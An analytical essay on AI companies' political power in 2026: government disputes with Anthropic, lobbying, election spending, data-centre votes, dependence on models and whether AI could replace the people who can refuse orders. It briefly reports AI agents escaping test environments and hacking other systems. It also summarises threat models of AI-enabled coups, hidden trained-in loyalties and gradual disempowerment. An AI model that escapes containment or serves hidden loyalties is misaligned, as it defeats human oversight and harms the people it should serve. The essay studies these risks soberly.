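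Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. It included a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models created a mandatory licence for new models. The government could have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, down from 90 in the draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry had wanted 14. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the text was otherwise nearly identical to the leaked draft. The companies' documented gain from the last round was therefore a 60-day reduction in a voluntary arrangement.

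The disclaimer was already in the draft when the calls came, so it shouldn't be credited to the companies. Contributors to Just Security, a law and policy journal, argue that the president couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress. If they are right, he would have given up little by including a disclaimer, whether or not any company had asked for one.

The companies' means of influence were ordinary too. They had access to the president, as oil companies and banks also do, and made an argument about competition with China. There is no public sign that anybody threatened to withhold a model. The order therefore fits the capital view at least as well as the separate-source view.

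The win also did not protect the companies for long, since Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic ten days later. Critics on both the left (the Center for American Progress) and the right (the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done*, 2026) describe the result as licensing in practice.

Tillipman identifies a slower way for the government to make a voluntary process compulsory. Agencies could give bidders a better rating if their models had been tested by the government. Once most bidders offered tested models, agencies could make testing a condition of winning a contract. Contractors would then pass the requirement on to the AI companies that supply them, so even an AI company that sold nothing to the government might have to comply. Security rules for cloud computing developed in a similar way, from guidance into a practical requirement and finally a law.

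The self-policing accord of September spared the companies binding rules, but this was not a victory for all of them, because some had wanted regulation. Anthropic had called in June for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers, and the three AI holders had asked for a standards body with federal oversight. Meta and Nvidia, which opposed that plan, got more of what they wanted from the voluntary arrangement, though neither clearly holds a frontier model. If control of such a model were decisive, we would expect the three holders to have done better.

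### Disputes without a result

Several other disputes were unresolved in early December. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could change how it designs its models. Such a change would directly affect its control of AI, whereas a fine alone would affect only its wealth.

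Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of the same two companies as soon as December. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The threat of market restriction is more informative than the threat of a fine, because European customers would lose the model too. If the Commission fined a company but left its model on sale, we would want to know whether officials had feared that loss.

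In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad but could still offer access through websites and apps. Technology already published would be exempt. These exceptions suit both Chinese developers of open-weight models and a government that wants Chinese technology to spread. Without a record of what the developers asked for, we cannot tell whether they influenced the draft.

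### What a defeat can show

Generals, banks and churches can have power and still lose to a state. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for about a week. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed the English monasteries and took their land. Anthropic's defeat in June is likewise consistent with all three views of AI control.

The difficulty of winning is better evidence of the loser's power than the outcome alone. Henry VIII's attack on the monasteries helped provoke a rising of tens of thousands of people in the north of England, so the Church could still rally people even as it lost. The table makes the same comparison for four American disputes.

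| Dispute in 2026 | What the companies could threaten | What the government could threaten | Who got more of what it wanted | What that side paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | To forbid some uses of Claude; a lawsuit | A federal ban and a supply-chain label | Neither | Anthropic lost a customer; the Pentagon lost Claude |
| Executive order | Public opposition | A stricter order | The companies | Very little |
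| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A lawsuit; refusal to cooperate on testing | Criminal and civil penalties | The government | Damage to its policy of exporting AI |
| GPT-5.6 | Public complaint | Export controls like those on Anthropic | The government | Criticism from its own allies |

The government's actions in June did some harm to its own AI policy. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) argues that the suspension set back the government's effort to persuade friendly countries to adopt American AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the export strategy no longer seemed relevant to the people making decisions (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). After the request to OpenAI, Sacks, who had attacked Anthropic as reckless two weeks before, warned that the restrictions risked undercutting the president's own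 plan for winning the AI race. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes the split.

These costs arose because other people wanted Anthropic's models or worried that they could no longer rely on American ones, not because Anthropic retaliated. Emerson's theory allows for power that is not used. But a sudden ban on exporting a popular aircraft or medicine would also anger foreign buyers and domestic investors. The costs show that Fable was valuable, which is already part of the capital view.

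Another question is whether the government had to bargain because it had no substitute. When the models came back, Lutnick released Mythos 5 four days before Fable, to organizations that protect important computer systems, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards and was more dangerous in the wrong hands. If danger had been the only consideration, we might have expected Fable first. The government may therefore have felt that these organizations needed Mythos. But this is weak evidence at best, because about 100 organizations are also much easier to vet than Fable's general users.

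Anthropic's defence weakens the case that the government depended on the company. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi could find the flaws in Amazon's report, the government could have used them for that work instead of Fable. But Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Dependence was therefore probably strongest in advanced cybersecurity, a narrow field where the government relaxed its restrictions first.

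No AI company has publicly threatened to withdraw its model from the American government unless a policy changed. If control of AI is a separate source of power, such threats should sometimes work. Anthropic came closest when it refused the Pentagon certain uses, but it was defending its own rules rather than demanding a change in some other policy. A bigger threat would probably have failed because OpenAI was ready to sign a contract. A joint refusal by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be much harder for the government to resist.

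But the government's wish to choose who receives restricted models suggests that control of AI could be a source of power that is passing from companies to the state. Military power changed hands in a similar way when European kings gradually took over the armed followings of their nobles, and it remained a source of power afterward. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Washington was blocking allies from the most powerful models and describes models as new instruments of American influence.

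Control of AI could become an independent source of power for states even if companies lost every dispute with them. Evidence for this would be an ally changing a policy to obtain a model when money or military pressure had not been enough. So far, the public record shows allies refusing and complaining, but none clearly conceding. The view that AI amplifies existing power explains those refusals more simply, as responses to a strong state using one more tool.

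### The disputes nobody sees

All of these cases became public, and they may differ from those that did not. Lutnick's letter was addressed to one company, and the public learned of it mainly because Anthropic had to explain why its newest models were no longer available. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through such private letters. There would be no public record if a company quietly dropped a feature after receiving one, or persuaded an official to abandon a rule before anybody had drafted it. The public cases therefore omit both sides' easiest victories, and we do not know which side has more of them.

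The visible cases also disproportionately involve one company, Anthropic. It had an unusually bad relationship with the Trump administration, and its planned stock market listing gave it a strong reason to settle. Google hardly appears, perhaps because it wants what the government wants or settles its differences privately. Companies in China have much less room to criticize the state in public, so even serious disputes there may stay hidden.

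The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, probably has a better sample in its files. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Its records could show how often officials asked for a change, how often the developer refused, and what happened next. But in June, administration officials told the office to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites.

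## Whether influence comes from dependence on AI or from money and lobbying

An official may give an AI company what it wants because the company paid for lobbyists and campaign advertising, as any rich company can, or because the official cannot do without the company's model. Paid influence would be ordinary economic power, as the capital view predicts, while dependence on the model might show that control of AI is a separate source of power. Money is easier to trace than dependence, because American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying.

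### Lobbying in Washington

The top technology companies spent more than $100 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Meta alone spent $26.29 million. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's spending nearly doubled from $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The table's amounts come from Issue One (2026), a group that tracks money in politics.

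| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Clearly an AI holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | No |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | Yes |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | No |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Yes |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | No |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Yes |

Meta spent three times as much on lobbying as Anthropic and five times as much as OpenAI, though it did not clearly have a frontier model. If influence depended only on lobbying budgets, Meta should usually beat both. It beat them in the dispute over a federally supervised standards body, but Nvidia, which spent less than Anthropic, was on Meta's side.

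Lobbying is also cheap for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 22 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of its revenue. Most large companies could afford as much, so the amounts alone can't explain why officials listen to one more than another. High spending may even be a sign of weakness. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that spending jumped again in the third quarter, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and possible further regulation.

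Lobbyists mostly provide information. Kickbacks are effectively banned, as cainhillier (2026) explains in *Capitol Hill Climbing*, so lobbyists brief congressional staff, suggest definitions of technical terms and sometimes draft bills. An AI holder has an advantage because it knows what its unreleased models can do, and officials often have to ask. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on, and the company has inside knowledge of all three. But we call a drug company's influence economic, even though it also knows more about its unreleased drugs than the regulator does.

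### Election spending in 2026

AI donors put much larger sums into elections, mainly through super PACs. These groups can raise and spend unlimited money for or against candidates if they name their donors and do not coordinate with the campaigns.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company had given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity.

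The rival network, Public First, wants stronger AI safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to its non-profit arm. Quartz (2026) described the gift as support for candidates who favour AI safeguards, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given the non-profit millions on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million himself.

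AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Other estimates for this race run as high as $27 million. The table combines Stan's figures with those in White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

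| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Bores; Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
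| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
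| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents in New York and lost. Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its candidate in South Carolina lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

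Success rates in safe seats are almost no evidence of influence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White examines Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake looked influential because it mostly sided with likely winners, as Dahl's chameleon senator did.

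The defeats are hard to interpret too. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans who might have lost by more without the advertising. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits voters' anger about data centres with helping Democrats, so AI money may have hurt some candidates more than it helped them.

Money may work better in contests that get little attention, or as a threat. A group affiliated with Leading the Future spent nearly $900,000 on Al Olszewski's opponent in a Montana Republican primary. Olszewski lost, and the Al Habtoor Research Centre (2026) quotes him saying that a grassroots candidate could not compete with such sums. The effect of a threat would not appear in election results, but a former Biden aide told Quartz that fear of attacks like these might stop some politicians from supporting regulation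 at all.

None of the donors needed a frontier model to make their donations. Andreessen and Horowitz are investors, and any billionaire could have donated the same amounts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's allies also wanted opposite things, so part of the $79 million in donations cancelled out.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, takes this count from the election site Ballotpedia. The successful measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Others imposed zoning rules or required a public vote on any project above a certain size. Just over half of the 41 were in Ohio, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*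 (2026).

Many of the votes were decided by wide margins. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that several Ohio measures passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote, although an affiliate of Leading the Future had spent heavily in the state.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 votes to 105. This was a doubtful victory for the industry, because the measure also covered other businesses and would not have affected the data centre already approved there. The mayor also argued that a city of Harwood's size could not afford the reviews. The measure's supporters blamed a campaign against it, according to the Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

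These votes show that rich companies cannot easily buy consent from people who expect to live with the noise and the electricity bills. The votes don't represent the whole country, since opponents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they have support, and a developer can often build in the next county. They also reveal little about dependence on AI, because voters could ban a data centre from their town without losing access to Claude or ChatGPT.

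### Comparing AI with tobacco, drugs and oil

Companies influence governments in many ways besides lobbying and election spending. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate.

They then looked for these methods in 100 news articles. Researchers on the project had collected the first 25 for their coverage of AI regulation and attempts to sway the debate about it. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people labelled each article separately, then discussed and resolved any disagreements. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for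 35, so applying the categories takes a lot of judgement.

The final count was 249 instances. Disregarding existing laws or interpreting them contentiously was among the most frequent types. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument justifying the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in 3 per cent of the Reuters sample, so the frequencies depend heavily on which articles are read. The low Reuters figure does not show that lobbying is rare, because journalists seldom see it. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to have measured whether any of the methods changed a law.

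They also compare AI companies with three older industries. Tobacco companies manipulated information and threatened governments, drug companies hired former regulators and paid for patients' groups, and oil companies sponsored university research. If AI companies get their way by the same methods, we don't need a fifth source of power to explain their influence. But the comparison and many of the 27 categories come from earlier studies of those industries. Because the categories are based partly on what tobacco companies did, anyone using them is likely to find similar behavior in AI companies.

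The study is also poorly suited to detecting a new source of influence. Its closest category to dependence is "economic coercion of government", and the researchers counted only explicit threats, so they would miss a ministry that quietly drops a rule because it needs a company's model. Their "Big AI" group also includes Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, so the results cannot separate companies that control advanced AI from other rich technology companies.

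### What customers did without a model

When the government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers lost both models for two weeks or more. This is a weak test of dependence because the models had been out for only three days. Few customers could have reorganized their work around them, and those who had could go back to an older Claude model or use OpenAI's.

One customer sued the government to regain access, which suggests that it had a low opinion of the alternatives. Most customers evidently kept buying from Anthropic after the interruption, since its revenue from July to September was higher than in the whole first half of the year. They also tolerated the restored Fable's stricter safeguards. Here a company that controls advanced AI changed what its customers could do and kept their business. But customers also tolerate unpopular changes from other software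 companies, especially when switching is inconvenient.

An earlier interruption gives more precise evidence. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round the block increased. People missed ChatGPT but quickly found a way to manage. Meanwhile it was OpenAI that gave in, by adding the privacy notices and age checks the regulator wanted. (Models do far more of people's work in 2026, so a ban might now hurt much more.)

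Surveys suggest that businesses can switch suppliers but usually don't. The investment firm Menlo Ventures found in mid-2025 that 11 per cent of the businesses it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet it estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50 to 25 per cent since 2023, while Anthropic's had risen to 32 per cent. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its estimates deserve some caution. Another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, found that 37 per cent of the companies it surveyed used at least five models, but that companies were finding it harder to switch as they built longer automated tasks around a particular model.

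When Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, Windsurf offered users a discount on Google's Gemini and let them connect their own Claude accounts. It regained direct access after Cognition bought it that July. Losing access hurt Windsurf but did not close it, and there is no sign that Anthropic used the cut-off to extract a concession.

### How far governments rely on one company

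Governments depend heavily on technology companies for cloud computing and other infrastructure, as Birhane and colleagues point out. They depend less on any particular model. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for a dollar, and Google offered its models for 47 cents. Such low prices suggest that agencies did not yet depend on these models, though the companies may have meant to create dependence later, once agencies had trained their staff and rewritten their procedures around a model.

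By February 2026 there were signs that the government depended on Anthropic. President Trump denounced the company and declared that the government did not need it, but in the same message he gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase out its products. Such a long phase-out suggests that Claude was hard to replace, but also that officials thought it could be done. The intelligence officials who kept trying to buy Anthropic's technology for the NSA were probably the most dependent on it.

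To show power, whoever controls an AI system would have to use others' dependence on it to make them comply, and the known attempts are unimpressive. In May 2023 Altman warned that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days, and the final law still contained rules for general-purpose models. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, but Europeans had many other models to choose from.

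In both cases, competition weakened the threat, as Emerson's theory predicts. A threat to withhold a model would be far more serious if no other company could supply a comparable one, but so far no company has kept such a lead for long.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Competition between models might not remove a deeper kind of dependence. Every established source of power needs the cooperation of many people. Armies need soldiers, states need officials, and companies need employees. David Hume observed in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might force his subjects to obey, but his own guards had to be willing to follow him.

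These people can bring down a leader by refusing to work. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers across Germany went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days, even though he had the soldiers and controlled Berlin.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems would no longer have to persuade, pay or frighten many people. They worry in particular about systems loyal to a single person, loyalties that a developer hides in a system during training, and a small group having sole access to the most capable models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route without a coup, in which states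 and companies have less reason to look after people's interests as they come to need people's work less.

The best argument for the separate-source view is that AI could do work without the human cooperation that money and authority cannot guarantee. A rich man's guards may desert, and a president's officials may resign or talk to journalists. People who draw power from the other four sources have always had to persuade others to do such work, but whoever controlled an AI that could do all of it would not have to.

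But the power might go to the model's user rather than its maker. A dictator who runs an open-weight model on his own computers strengthens the power he already has, as the amplifier view predicts. If he rents a closed model, he needs the consent of one company instead of 100,000 soldiers, because the company decides in training which orders the model will refuse. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons was a small example of this. Anthropic's conditions resembled objections that reluctant officers might otherwise have raised.

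A government that replaces its officials with AI may also lose the people who could challenge the AI company. Birhane and colleagues warn that agencies would then be less able to check what industry tells them about proposed policies.

### Signs that cooperation matters less

The most obvious sign would be an organization whose output grows while its staff does not, but this is not enough on its own because machines have had the same effect for centuries. American farms produce far more than they did in 1900 with far fewer workers, yet tractor makers do not have political control of rural areas. We would also need to see what happens when the remaining staff refuse to do something.

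Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 engineers resign in protest. If people do all the work, output falls by about 40 per cent. If AI does 80 per cent of the work, the resignations affect only 40 per cent of the remaining fifth, so output falls by 8 per cent. But if engineers still have to check everything the AI produces, and they were already fully occupied, losing 400 of them could hold up 40 per cent of the output. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to the staff's leverage unless we also know how much human supervision the AI needs.

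A strike that fails because AI keeps a service running would be good evidence, especially if managers had given in to a similar strike before. A decline in what leaders offer their staff to keep them loyal would also be good evidence. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the board gave in. If employees at a leading AI company made the same threat in a few years' time and the directors were willing to let them leave, that would suggest the company had become much less dependent on its staff.

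### AI research at Anthropic

AI companies should show the change first, since they have the best models and can use them before anyone else. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times their 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line.

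Writing code is only part of research. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, a very fast rise from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had access to some of Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

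A doubling is large, but much smaller than the 45-fold rise in code. The two figures have different starting points and measure different things, so we should not expect them to match. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat lines of code as output. AI can write long programs that people would have written more briefly, and researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The company also had reasons to overstate its figures, to impress investors, or to understate them, to reassure regulators. METR concluded that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so we cannot assume the company always exaggerates. In November Anthropic announced that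 it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

None of these figures shows that Anthropic can operate without its staff. It grew from about 40 employees in 2022 to well over 1,000 by 2025, so its output and staff grew together for most of its history. We also don't know what would happen if its engineers refused to review Claude's work.

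Under the capital view, a leading company stays ahead because customers' payments buy more chips and researchers. If Claude itself makes the next Claude better, Anthropic also gains from controlling a model before it sells anything, and a richer company without a comparable model can't easily buy the same advantage. To measure this, researchers would need to compare developers with similar budgets and numbers of chips, where only one had a much better model to use internally. Published data don't yet allow that comparison.

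### People whom AI companies still need

An AI holder that replaces its employees still depends on other people. It needs electricity, and it needs chips, which come from a few factories and their engineers. It also needs permission to operate, which Anthropic lost in one afternoon in June. The voters who banned data centres in Ohio also withheld cooperation that AI could not replace, because models cannot vote.

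As with the merchants whose taxes paid for armies, the suppliers' share of control depends on whether they can set conditions. A chip maker that only charges a high price takes some of the holder's profit, but if it could insist that the holder serve a particular army, it would also gain some control over the AI. The American government comes closest to setting such conditions, through export controls and its part in choosing who receives restricted models.

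Competition also limits the power of those who control AI. As long as several companies sell similar models, a leader who wants to replace officials with AI can choose the model with the fewest conditions, as the Pentagon did when it turned to OpenAI. Most of the officials' leverage would then pass to the leader, and very little to the company. The company would gain that leverage only if the other models were much worse or their makers had all set the same conditions.

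Physical work is a further obstacle. The models of 2026 are best at tasks done on a computer, such as programming and analysis. To guard a palace or clear a street, AI would need machines that somebody has to build, move and repair. A ruler could therefore do without many of his analysts but still depend on his guards, whom the ruler in Hume's example had to persuade.
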